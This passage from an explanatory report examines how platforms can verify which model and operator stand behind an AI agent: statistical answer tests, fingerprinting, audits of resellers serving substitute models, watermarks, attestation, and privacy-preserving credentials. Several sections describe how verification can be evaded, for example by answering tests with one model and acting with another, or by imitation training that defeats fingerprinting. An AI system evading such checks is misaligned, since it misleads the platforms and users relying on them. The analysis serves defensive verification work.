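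| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm | Prototype with public code |

All five methods favour operators who rent from a recognised company. A hobbyist who runs an attested agent on a server at home can't prove that nobody has tampered with the hardware, because the hobbyist could have done it. A forum could still admit such agents, but would have to treat their attestation reports as little more than signed declarations by the operator.

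## Identifying a model from its answers

A platform that gets no proof from a vendor or a processor can still question the agent and compare its answers with those of a known model. Asking the agent which model it runs on is not much use. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models often gave their family and developer correctly, but got details such as their size right less than 5% of the time. Even the family name became unreliable when a hidden instruction told the model it was Meta's Llama.

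Researchers identify models by comparing their answers statistically. They developed most of these tests for customers who suspect a company of charging for one model and serving a cheaper one. An agent's account is harder to test than a company's model service.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A tester therefore needs many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed the following method:

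1. Send the same prompts, several times each, to the service and to a reference copy of the claimed model.
2. Compute a distance between the two sets of answers.
3. Work out how often a distance that large would arise by chance if both sets came from the same model.

Their distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It depends on a measure of similarity between two answers, written k. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both answers have the same token. If x and x′ are two answers from the reference, y and y′ are two from the service, and E means the average over all such pairs, then:

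```
MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]
```

The first two terms measure how alike the answers are within each set, and the last measures how alike they are across the sets. If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal, so the result is close to zero.

Suppose the prompt is "Name a colour". The reference model answers blue, blue, blue, green, and the account answers blue, green, green, green. Let k be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Within each set, three of the six pairs match, so k averages 0.5. Across the sets, 6 of the 16 pairs match, so k averages 0.375. The squared distance between the sets is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

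To find out whether 0.25 is large, the tester mixes the eight answers together and divides them into two groups of four in every possible way:

| Blue answers in the first group | Number of ways | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | −0.33 |
| 1 or 3 | 32 | 0.25 |
| 0 or 4 | 2 | 2 |

The estimate can fall below zero in small samples. A distance of at least 0.25 occurs in 34 of the 70 cases (49%), so these answers are no evidence of a different model. With 40 answers from each side in the same proportions, a distance as large as the observed one would occur by chance only about once in 67,000 times.

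Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text, and collected an average of ten answers per snippet from each of the two models being compared. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model 77% of the time in the median case. It detected every replacement of one model with another except some within the Llama family, where the detection rate was about 75%.

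The test is much weaker if the service uses the substitute for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from a compressed copy of the model, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one. Compression may not matter to a forum, but it would matter if a different model wrote a fifth of an agent's posts.

### Allowing for honest differences

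Honest companies also run the same model with different settings, such as temperature, which controls how much the model's choices vary. Testers who treat every such difference as cheating will accuse honest companies, but if they ignore all of them, they may miss cases where a company has substituted another model.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with this by running the claimed model on their own machine and calculating how improbable each of the service's answers is under that model. They express this as a score:

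```
score = (surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation
```

An answer's surprisal is higher when its words are less probable. Its score is the number of standard deviations its surprisal is above the average for that prompt. If the average is 40 and the standard deviation is 5, an answer with a surprisal of 60 scores 4. The tester finds the temperature at which the scores average zero, which removes most differences that affect all the answers. The service fails the test if more answers still score above 3 than honest settings would produce.

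The test used two current open-weight models, with 200 answers per audit. The table shows how often the test detected a service that diverted some requests to a closely related model. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and longer ones at most 400. The false-alarm rates are the highest found among 26 ordinary honest services.

| Claimed model and answer length | 5% diverted | 10% diverted | 25% diverted | Highest false-alarm rate |
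|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | 9% | 33% | 73% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, longer | 19% | 69% | 98% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B, short | 29% | 89% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, longer | 95% | 100% | 100% | 6.9% |

Mei and colleagues also adjusted two older tests, including the one based on MMD, to tolerate the same honest settings. Neither ever detected a 10% diversion to the main substitute when answers were short. Each audit with the new test costs less than 16 cents in fees to the service and uses a few minutes of graphics processor time.

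However, when the substitute was the previous Qwen release, hosted by Qwen's own developer, the test almost never detected it in longer answers, even if the substitute handled a quarter of the requests. The tester also needs the claimed model's weights, which rules out closed models. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the MMD test needs only text from each side of the comparison. A platform could therefore use the MMD test on a closed model by buying reference answers from the vendor.

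### Audits of model services

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those produced by Meta's published weights. Some services' answers differed as much as a different model's would have. This doesn't show that the companies had swapped models, because compression or a software error could also change the answers.

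The evidence of substitution is stronger for unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 resellers whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 academic papers. In late 2025, they tested eight models at each of three resellers using LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models. Of the 24 services, 11 matched the wrong model. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

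To check their tools, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran services whose real models they knew. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. The MMD test had a similar false-alarm rate, 4.7%, but missed 18.7% of substitutions. LLMmap's false-alarm rate would produce fewer than one mistaken failure among 24 services on average, so most of the 11 failures were probably real. But seven of them matched another model from the same developer, in some cases a newer one. Only four matched a different developer's model, which is the clearest sign of a false claim.

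A service can also pass the test and still perform badly. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model but answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The resellers may have been running the real model with less time to reason.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, audited ten gateways, which sell access to several vendors' models through one account. They asked 55 questions five times each and trained a classifier to recognise each model's answers. The classifier recognised 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service. Of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, five had between 89% and 97% of their answers attributed to it, and the other four had between 13% and 71%. Those four may have sent some requests to another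 model, but the test can't establish why the answers differed.

Services that run the same model can also look different. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared 15 pairs of providers offering the same model. Their test found a difference in 14 pairs, which they attribute to compression and low-level software. A platform that treated every detectable difference as proof of a false claim would therefore reject many honest operators because they used a different host from the platform's reference host.

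### Picking one model out of many

These comparisons start from a claimed model. If the operator hasn't named one, or the claim looks false, the platform can try model fingerprinting. The platform collects answers from many known models in advance, then looks for the model whose answers are closest to the account's.

Very short answers can be enough to identify a model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) gave 165 models ten tasks in four languages, such as picking a random number, naming a favourite colour or giving the result of a coin flip. The whole survey cost about $34. Models are bad at answering randomly, and they differ in which answers they give most often. Asked 30 times for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47.

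When set to make both kinds of error at the same rate, the test rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. With only eight of the 40 combinations of task and language, or about 120 answers, the error rate was 10.6%. Even the lower rate would be a problem on a platform where most operators are honest. If 50 out of 1,000 accounts claimed the wrong model, the test would catch about 46 of them but also flag about 69 honest accounts, so a failed test would be a reason to investigate an account further but not to ban it.

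Bruckner also tried to identify each model's family from its nearest neighbour among the other models. This was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Some of the odd results may reflect how the models were made more than flaws in the test. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen model. NVIDIA built one of its Nemotron models from Llama, but that model's answers were closer to Qwen's, apparently because heavy further training had overwritten the patterns inherited from Llama.

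Bruckner left out models that always reason before answering, because the hidden reasoning may change which word they choose. The 7.3% figure therefore doesn't apply to these models, which include some flagships that operators may want for their agents.

Longer answers contain more clues. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports 98% accuracy in naming the underlying model from a few turns of ordinary conversation. The classifier chose from a known set of models, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy on models outside that set. A classifier that always has to choose from its list will misidentify any such model. Lin and colleagues avoid this by training a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of 24 models. When they tested five other models, none of the classifiers mistook any of them for the model it was trained to recognize.

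Fingerprinting can also estimate what share of a service's answers comes from a substitute model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin ask for random numbers or strings and count the answers that would be unusual for the claimed model. Suppose the claimed model gives unusual answers 2% of the time, a known substitute gives them 52% of the time, and the service gives them 17% of the time. The substitute's share is (17 − 2) / (52 − 2), or 30%. In tests on commercial services, the method detected a 30% share 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false alarms. These results cover only pairs of models whose answers differed enough for the test to work.

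### Watermarks and AgentDID

A vendor can make its model's text easier to identify by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. In one common design, the vendor's software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in two before each token, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one half. In 200 tokens of unwatermarked text, about 100 would come from the favoured half, with a standard deviation of about 7. If 140 do, the text is almost certainly watermarked. In a 20-token comment, the same proportion would be 14 tokens, and about 6% of unwatermarked comments of that length would have at least that many by chance.

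Anyone checking this kind of watermark needs the secret key, and could use the same key to forge it. A publicly detectable watermark has two keys, like a digital signature. The vendor uses the private key to add the pattern, and anyone can check for it with the public key.

In *AgentDID*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use such a watermark to check an agent's claim about its model before the agent receives a credential. The agent, which has a decentralized identifier, sends the issuer a signed request stating which model it runs on. The issuer sends back a fresh prompt and runs the public detector on the agent's answer. If the detector finds the watermark, the issuer accepts the claim and can include it in a signed credential, which the agent then shows to others.

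The check is better than an operator's unsupported declaration because the operator has to produce new text from a watermarked model. But it works only if the vendor has added a publicly detectable watermark. The watermark may also identify the vendor but not the specific model, since Cai and colleagues note that several models can have the same one.

An operator may answer tests with one model and act with another. AgentDID checks the watermark when it issues the credential, and from then on treats the model as a fixed part of the agent's identity. When another agent later deals with the credential's holder, it can check that the holder responds in time, can use its tools and has kept the context of their conversation, but none of these checks identifies the model.

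Xu, Liu and colleagues prove that an attacker has only a negligible chance of passing with a forged identity, assuming that the watermark is secure and the issuer is honest. The proof shows that nobody can present a credential for an agent unless a trusted issuer issued it to that agent. It doesn't show that the agent still uses the model named in the credential.

### Why agents are harder to test

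Someone testing a model service can send it a question and read the model's answer. A platform has much less control when testing an agent's account, because the operator's instructions, tools and software all affect the answer. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), a study of coding agents, explains that these factors can alter the patterns used in model tests.

Hidden instructions alone can cause a false alarm. Mei and colleagues tested one service that openly adds its own instructions to customers' requests, and their test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. Nearly every agent has such instructions. A platform could give its reference model the same instructions, but only if the operator disclosed them truthfully. Otherwise the platform would need a less sensitive test, which would miss more substitutions.

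*CAPTA* (2026) describes a test designed for agents that repeatedly asks multiple-choice questions and compares the agent's choices with those of known models. Suppose that on one question, model A chooses the first option 80% of the time and model B chooses it 40% of the time. If the agent chooses it in four out of five attempts, that result is about five times as likely if the agent runs on A as if it runs on B. With the same result on four such questions, the combined answers would be about 800 times as likely to come from A as from B.

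This calculation assumes that the answers are independent. That is reasonable for a model service that treats each request separately, but an agent with a memory may repeat its first answer, in which case five identical answers provide little more evidence than one.

An agent's actions can also help identify its model. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* notes that two coding agents can arrive at the same correct fix after inspecting and testing the code in different ways. *AgentTrace* (2026) uses an agent's tool calls, and any errors they cause, to identify which of a known set of models is behind it. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a study that used the actions and timings a website recorded to tell apart 14 models behind browsing agents. A shop that agents visit through a browser could collect this evidence, but a forum like Moltbook would get much less of it.

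The forum also receives few messages. If an agent visits every four hours and answers one question each time, collecting 120 answers takes 20 days and collecting 200 takes 33. The operator may change the model or the instructions in the meantime. The platform could ask all the questions at once, but the operator could then recognise the test more easily. A cautious agent may also refuse to answer, since ignoring strangers' instructions is a sensible defence against hijacking.

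Many agents use several models. For example, an honest operator might use a cheap model to choose which threads to read and an expensive one to write the replies. Tests on the replies would provide no information about the cheap model, even though it decides what the agent responds to. If both models write replies, a test for partial substitution may flag the account even though the operator has declared both.

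The operator's software can also rewrite a model's text before posting it. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* reports that its method for linking conversations remained useful when another model paraphrased every reply. But after such a rewrite, it is unclear whether the platform should try to identify the model that generated the original reply or the one that reworded it.

Training models on one another's answers is also making them harder to tell apart. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of training their models on Claude's answers. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite work showing that further training can make a weaker model pass as another in fingerprinting tests. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues warn that a good enough imitation could pass both LLMmap and the MMD test.

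A platform can avoid some of these problems by comparing an account's answers with its earlier ones. Gao and colleagues point out that the reference answers can come from the same service at an earlier date. The platform then doesn't need a copy of the model or the agent's instructions. If the operator switched to a cheaper model, the answers might change noticeably. But new instructions could have the same effect, so the platform would still have to ask the operator what had changed.

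Platforms can also compare accounts with one another. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* describes a method for judging whether two conversations come from the same agent, even without training data from that agent. When the method scored one pair of conversations from the same agent and one pair from different agents, the same-agent pair got the higher score 77% of the time. With 50 conversations per agent, this rose to 94%. The method could help a platform find accounts run by copies of one agent, even if the platform can't tell which model they use.

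## What each method reveals

Testing an agent's answers can show which accounts are linked, even if their operators wanted to keep that private. The other methods also tend to disclose more than the platform set out to check. The extra information may be about the operator, the person the agent works for, or unrelated people who use the same model vendor.

| Method | What the platform learns | What others learn |
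|---|---|---|
| Signed requests | A key and web address that stay the same on every site | Sites that pool their records can link the agent's visits |
| Delegation token | Which user the agent acts for and what it may do | The identity provider learns where the agent goes |
| Company credential (vLEI) | The company's legal name | Little, since the company's record is already public |
| Proof of personhood | That a unique human backs the agent | The issuer checks a document or scans part of the body |
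| Fee or deposit | That someone paid | The payment company learns who paid whom |
| Test for being an AI | The answer and how long it took | The agent's model vendor sees the puzzle |
| Proof of inference | The agent's full prompt, which may include private notes | The vendor learns which answers someone wants to check |
| Hardware attestation | The software, its patch level and often a processor identifier | A checking service run by the chip maker may see the same report |
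| Tests on a model's answers | The likely model, and perhaps which accounts share an agent | Nothing, unless the platform shares the results |
| Search of a vendor's logs | Nothing directly | The vendor examines the sessions of uninvolved customers |

### Lasting keys and named operators

Suppose Dana runs her own agent with its own signing key, and in one week it visits a clinic's website, a job board and a political forum. Under Web Bot Auth, each signed request includes a hash of the agent's public key and the address of its key directory, so all three sites receive the same two values. Anyone who combines the sites' records can see that one agent made all three visits. If the agent ever orders something to Dana's home, the record of that order can link her name to all of those visits.

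Dana could instead use an agent from Acme, which signs requests for all its customers with one key. A site then learns only that the request came from one of Acme's customers. The more of those customers visit the site, the better this hides Dana. The site can't block one of them without blocking Acme entirely or asking Acme for help.

A delegation token moves some of this knowledge to the identity provider. The provider signs each token for use at a particular site, so it can build a list of every site Dana's agent has visited.

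A company loses little privacy when it is named as an agent's operator, but an individual may lose a great deal, for example if their agent publishes criticism of a government. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues point out in *Personhood credentials* (2024) that marginalised groups and people under authoritarian governments rely on anonymity to speak without fear of retribution. They also note that around 850 million people have no official identification, so a platform that requires documents would exclude them.

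Document checks also collect more than the platform needs if it only wants to know that a person exists, and someone then has to protect the copies. The check may still fail, because fraudsters can buy photos of people holding up their passports.

### Iris scans and the regulators

A platform that accepts a World ID learns very little about the holder. The issuer, World, collects the sensitive data. Its device, the Orb, photographs a person's eyes and face and turns the iris images into a numerical code, which World compares with the codes of everyone who registered earlier. People can't change their irises the way they can change a leaked password.

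The most detailed public decision on this comes from BayLDA (2025), the regulator in Bavaria, where World had its European subsidiary. BayLDA reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation for storing iris codes as plain text from July 2023 to May 2024. It ordered the foundation to erase codes collected from July 2023 onward, to ask for explicit consent in future, and to let users have their data erased. Those orders apply only once the decision is final, and Euronews (2024) reported that World had appealed.

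World argued that its iris codes weren't personal data, because it didn't link them to names and wanted to know only whether someone was a unique person. That is hard to accept, since the system works by recognising the same individual on a second visit. World argued more convincingly that a thief would have had trouble matching a stolen code to a face, because ordinary photographs don't contain enough detail to produce an iris code and World kept its algorithm secret.

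World objected to erasure on request because a person whose code has been erased can register again. That breaks the limit of one credential per person, which World said would defeat the purpose of the system. BayLDA ordered World to offer erasure anyway.

In May 2024, World replaced the stored codes with shares held by separate parties. In a simplified example, the number 58 could be split into 93 and 65, which add up to 158, with only the last two digits of the sum kept. Either share alone is a random number. The parties can compare a new code with the shares without recombining them. This makes theft much harder. But the parties included World's own subsidiary and Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World, so the separation depended partly on contracts that penalised them for merging their shares. BayLDA ordered the erasure of the shares too.

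Other regulators have objected to how World recruits people as well as to what it stores:

- Hong Kong ordered World to stop in May 2024, by which time it had scanned 8,302 people there, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).
- Brazil prohibited World from paying people in cryptocurrency to register, in an order that took effect in January 2025 (ID Tech's *Brazil Bans World ID Crypto Program*).
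- The Philippines issued a cease-and-desist order that September. BusinessWorld's *Tools for Humanity asked to stop operations* lists the grounds, which included excessive collection and consent obtained through undue influence.
- Thailand ordered the deletion of 1.2 million iris scans in November 2025, as reported in The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data*.

Colombia has gone furthest, ordering World to close its iris-scanning operation. Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure of World Foundation* dates the original order to October 3, 2025. The order also required World to delete its iris templates, and the company had nearly two million registered users in the country, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*. Moss (2026), in *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin’s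 Iris-Scanning Operation*, reported in July that the regulator had made the order final.

Spain's position is less settled. It suspended World's data collection in March 2024, and a court upheld the suspension, according to the law firm Letslaw. World planned to reopen in Barcelona in February 2026 with a new design. Users would keep their biometric data on their phones, and the Orb would send out only data that World considers anonymous. World also planned to offer subscriptions and other benefits instead of cryptocurrency.

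Spain's data protection agency, AEPD (2026), warned that the plan might break EU law. It suspected that World was still processing biometric data, and noted that "your device" seemed in practice to mean World's own app, which limits the user's control. The warning was neither a ban nor a finding that World had broken the law (PPC Land, 2026).

World has continued to expand elsewhere. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, described new products in October that include agent verification. A platform that relied on World IDs alone would exclude operators in some countries because of decisions by regulators there.

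### What an attestation report gives away

Attestation reports can identify a machine as reliably as a signing key identifies an agent. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, explains that every report in Intel's standard format carries an identifier for the processor. Two platforms that receive reports from the same server can therefore tell that the reports came from one machine, even if the agents on it use different names and keys.

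Intel's ownership endorsements use a related identifier that changes when the machine's owner performs a factory reset. A reset breaks the link with earlier reports but also invalidates the endorsement, so the owner needs a new one before a careful platform will accept the machine. Operators who rent a server usually can't reset it.

The identifier may also lead to the operator's name. A government that knows which processor an agent used, and when, can ask the data-centre company who was renting it. In the US, a national security letter can demand records while forbidding the company to tell its customer. The US government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023, according to the Ritual engineer.

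The measurements show what software the operator runs. If the software is public, a platform can look up the exact version, and the patch level shows whether the machine lacks a security update. An honest platform needs this information to decide whether to trust the report, but an attacker could use it to choose a target. An operator that keeps its software secret reveals less, but the platform can't interpret the measurements it sends.

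### Searches of a vendor's logs

Tracing an agent through its model vendor requires no identification in advance, so most operators never have to disclose anything. Chocron and colleagues see this as the main privacy advantage of their scheme. But when an authority makes a request, the vendor has to score every session active in the search window, and almost all of those belong to people with no connection to the case.

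The vendor runs the entire search itself, so the authority doesn't see the unrelated conversations. Chocron and colleagues also require the vendor to authenticate each request, check that it has a legitimate basis, limit how many requests an authority can make and keep a record for audit. Even so, false matches at a large vendor could expose many uninvolved accounts to its staff.

These safeguards depend heavily on who can make requests. The proposal allows requests from police, platforms' abuse teams, infrastructure companies and other accountable organisations. The vendor keeps each request secret from the operator, which makes sense during a fraud investigation but also prevents an innocent customer from challenging a search. A government could use the same kind of request to find out who runs an agent that criticises it, and the vendor would have to recognise that the request was illegitimate.

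Agents' logs can be sensitive. Chocron and colleagues published most of the data from their experiments but withheld the raw conversation logs of their hacking agents. Although the agents had attacked only test systems, a few of the logs contained personal information that the researchers couldn't remove without distorting the data.

### Group signatures and Direct Anonymous Attestation

Cryptographers have developed several ways to prove a fact about an agent without identifying it. In a group signature scheme, a manager gives each member a different private key, but anyone can check all their signatures with a single public key. If Acme belongs to a group of 500 approved operators, a forum can verify that one of the 500 signed a post, but not which one, or whether the same member also signed yesterday's post. The manager can identify the signer if someone complains, so members must trust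 the manager not to do this without good reason.

Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) removes the manager's power to identify signers. It was designed for security chips such as the TPM. The chip proves that it holds a key certified by an approved issuer without showing which key, and not even the issuer can tell which chip signed. The chip can also include a pseudonym that stays the same within a site but differs between sites.

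Intel used a related scheme, EPID, for its earlier attestation service, and later replaced it with certificates for individual processors. The change gave operators somewhat less privacy, but it limits the damage from a stolen key because every false report signed with that key identifies the same machine. Under DAA without pseudonyms, an attacker with one extracted key could pose as any number of machines until someone found the key and blocklisted it.

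### Blind-signed tokens, step by step

Privacy Pass is a system of anonymous tokens for websites. Its designers wanted to spare people repeated CAPTCHAs, and the IETF published its main standards in 2024. An issuer checks something about a visitor, such as whether it has a paid account, and signs tokens that the visitor can redeem on other sites. In one version, the issuer uses a blind signature to sign each token without seeing it.

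Suppose the issuer has the toy RSA keys used earlier, where 33 and 3 are public and 7 is private, and Acme's agent wants a token to spend at a forum.

1. The agent picks a random token, 4, and a random blinding number, 8.
2. It computes 8³ = 512, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33. It multiplies the token by 17 to get 68, which leaves a remainder of 2, and sends 2 to the issuer.
3. The issuer checks Acme's account and signs what it received. It computes 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 29, and returns 29.
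4. The agent removes the blinding by finding a number that, multiplied by 8, also leaves a remainder of 29. That number is 16, because 8 × 16 = 128.
5. The agent later gives the forum the token, 4, and the signature, 16. The forum computes 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the signature is valid. It records the token as spent.

The issuer knows that Acme asked for a token, and has seen the numbers 2 and 29. The forum has seen 4 and 16, and knows that the issuer approved somebody. Comparing their records wouldn't help them link the token to Acme, because other tokens could have produced the same request. For example, a token of 5 with a blinding number of 28 would also have given 2. Real tokens are far too long for anyone to guess.

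The issuer and the forum could still identify Acme in other ways. If the issuer signed only one token that morning and the forum received one a second later, the match would be obvious. Acme's network address could also reveal it. A dishonest issuer might mark all of Acme's tokens by signing them with a key it uses for no other customer, so customers need a way to check that everyone gets the same public key.

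The token shows the forum only that the agent passed the issuer's check. It gives no evidence about the agent's model and no way to tell whether the next visitor is the same agent.

### Limited uses and site-specific pseudonyms

With single-use tokens, the issuer controls how many an operator receives. An operator can instead collect one anonymous credential that works a limited number of times, say three times a day on each site. Each use produces a tag computed from the credential's secret, the site, the date and a counter from 1 to 3. The agent also gives a zero-knowledge proof that it computed the tag correctly. Monday's tags might be 511, 902 and 137. A fourth use would have to repeat one of them, and the site would refuse it. On Tuesday the agent computes three new tags, which nobody can connect with Monday's.

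Some designs for anonymous digital cash also identify anyone who uses a tag twice. Suppose Acme's customer number is 42. For each tag, its software also fixes a secret number, say 5. The site sends a random challenge, and the software has to answer with 42 plus 5 times the challenge. If the challenge is 3, the answer is 57. The site doesn't know the secret number, so this answer is consistent with any customer number, and a customer who uses each tag only once stays anonymous. If Acme reuses the tag and gets a challenge of 10, it has to answer 92. The answers differ by 35 and the challenges by 7, so the site can calculate that the secret number is 35 ÷ 7 = 5 and the customer number is 57 − 5 × 3 = 42.

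Forums usually need to recognise returning visitors, because reputations and conversations depend on it. A site-specific pseudonym allows this. The agent's software creates the pseudonym by combining the credential's secret with the site's name, and proves that the secret belongs to a valid credential. The forum might always see 8812 and a shop always 3097, but neither can tell that the two numbers have the same owner. If the issuer signed the secret blindly, it can't connect the two numbers either.

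### Banning someone the platform can't recognise

The more a technique hides from a platform, the harder it is for the platform to keep an abuser out.

| Technique | Can sites link an agent's visits? | How a site can stop an abuser |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signing key | Yes, across all sites | Block the key |
| Group signature | No | Ask the manager to identify the signer |
| DAA | Only on one site, if it uses pseudonyms | Block the pseudonym |
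| Privacy Pass token | No | Refuse the issuer's tokens, or wait for the abuser's to run out |
| Limited-use credential | No, within the limit | Wait for the limit to take effect |
| Site-specific pseudonym | Only on one site | Block the pseudonym |

With single-use tokens, a forum that deletes a spam post can't tell the issuer whose tokens to stop. It can only ask the issuer to give everyone fewer tokens. A limit of three posts a day would stop a flood of spam, but not an agent that posts one fraudulent offer a day.

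EPID was unusual in letting a platform ban an abuser without finding out who it was. The platform could put the abuser's signature on a list, and every later visitor had to prove that its own key hadn't made that signature. But the proof got longer with every signature on the list, and honest visitors had to do the extra work.

Stolen keys are also harder to notice with unlinkable tokens. If someone uses Acme's ordinary signing key from another country, a site may see that the pattern has changed. Unlinkable tokens have no pattern, so the thief's visits look like anyone else's. Acme may find out only when its allowance runs out early.

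Giving credentials a short lifetime, such as 30 days, limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. It also reduces the information the issuer has to keep for cancelling credentials. But the holder has to renew more often, and the issuer learns from each renewal that the holder is still active.

### Personhood credentials for agents

Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials with two main requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and the person has a different pseudonym on each site so that nobody can link their activity across sites, even if the sites and the issuer work together. The issuer could be a government that gives a credential to everyone with a tax number, so the scheme doesn't require biometrics. Some of the researchers worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive co-founded World, but they don't endorse any particular system.

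A site can suspend a credential that someone has used to break its rules. This prevents the credential from being used to open another account there, without revealing the person's name to the site. Other sites aren't notified of the suspension, so a scammer banned from one marketplace can start again on another.

Adler and colleagues prefer several competing issuers to one. If a forum accepts credentials from five issuers, a person can open up to five accounts, and someone banned from one still has four others. A ban would be much more effective with a single issuer, but that issuer could shut a person out of every site that required its credential. Five accounts is few compared with the thousands that spammers use today, so allowing them seems acceptable for most forums, though the extra accounts would matter more in a vote.

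For agents, the credential would work much like World's AgentKit. If an agent caused harm and the person behind it did nothing about it, the site could temporarily suspend the credential, preventing the person from vouching for any agent there. An auction site could also detect when seemingly separate bidders all belonged to one person.

A suspension doesn't compensate victims, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a victim who wants to sue needs to know who owns the agent, which the credential doesn't reveal. A platform could use credentials to limit everyday abuse and rely on tracing through the model vendor for serious cases.

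Personhood credentials don't prevent every kind of tracking. Sites can still recognise a browser by its settings or compare writing styles across accounts. If a person's agent uses separate pseudonyms on two forums but writes the same way on both, someone may be able to tell that the accounts belong to the same person.

### From agents to people

The main worry about all these schemes is that rules for identifying agents will end up applying to people. An agent can avoid identifying itself by using an ordinary browser, as Amazon accused Perplexity's agent of doing. To enforce a rule against such agents, a site has to find them among its human visitors, and the simplest way is to ask all visitors to prove they are human.

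Even a voluntary credential can become hard to refuse. In Adler and colleagues' account, the owners of trustworthy agents verify first because they have the most to gain. The remaining agents then look worse on average, which gives the owners of the better ones a reason to verify too. Eventually, a site can treat any unverified agent as suspect. Adler and colleagues regard this as useful because it puts pressure on bad operators without a legal requirement.

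The same process could affect people with good reasons to stay unverified. Adler and colleagues warn that others might discount what they write or even label it disinformation, and that a hostile government could silence critics by denying them credentials. Companies might also steer users towards schemes that are easier to use but less private. Chinese authorities have proposed a national system that would tie online activity to legal identities, and privacy advocates have criticised the proposal.

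Adler and colleagues answer that doing nothing also has risks. If agents overwhelm online services, institutions may demand legal identification from everyone, and a credential that shows only that its holder is human would be much less intrusive. That is a good argument for personhood credentials over passport scans, but it is weaker against the critics' main concern, because once most people have a credential, a site loses very little by requiring one, whether or not it has a problem with agents.

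Adler and colleagues expect credentials to exclude people less if sites require them only for extra features. A forum, for example, could let anyone read and post but require a credential to vote or to run several agents.
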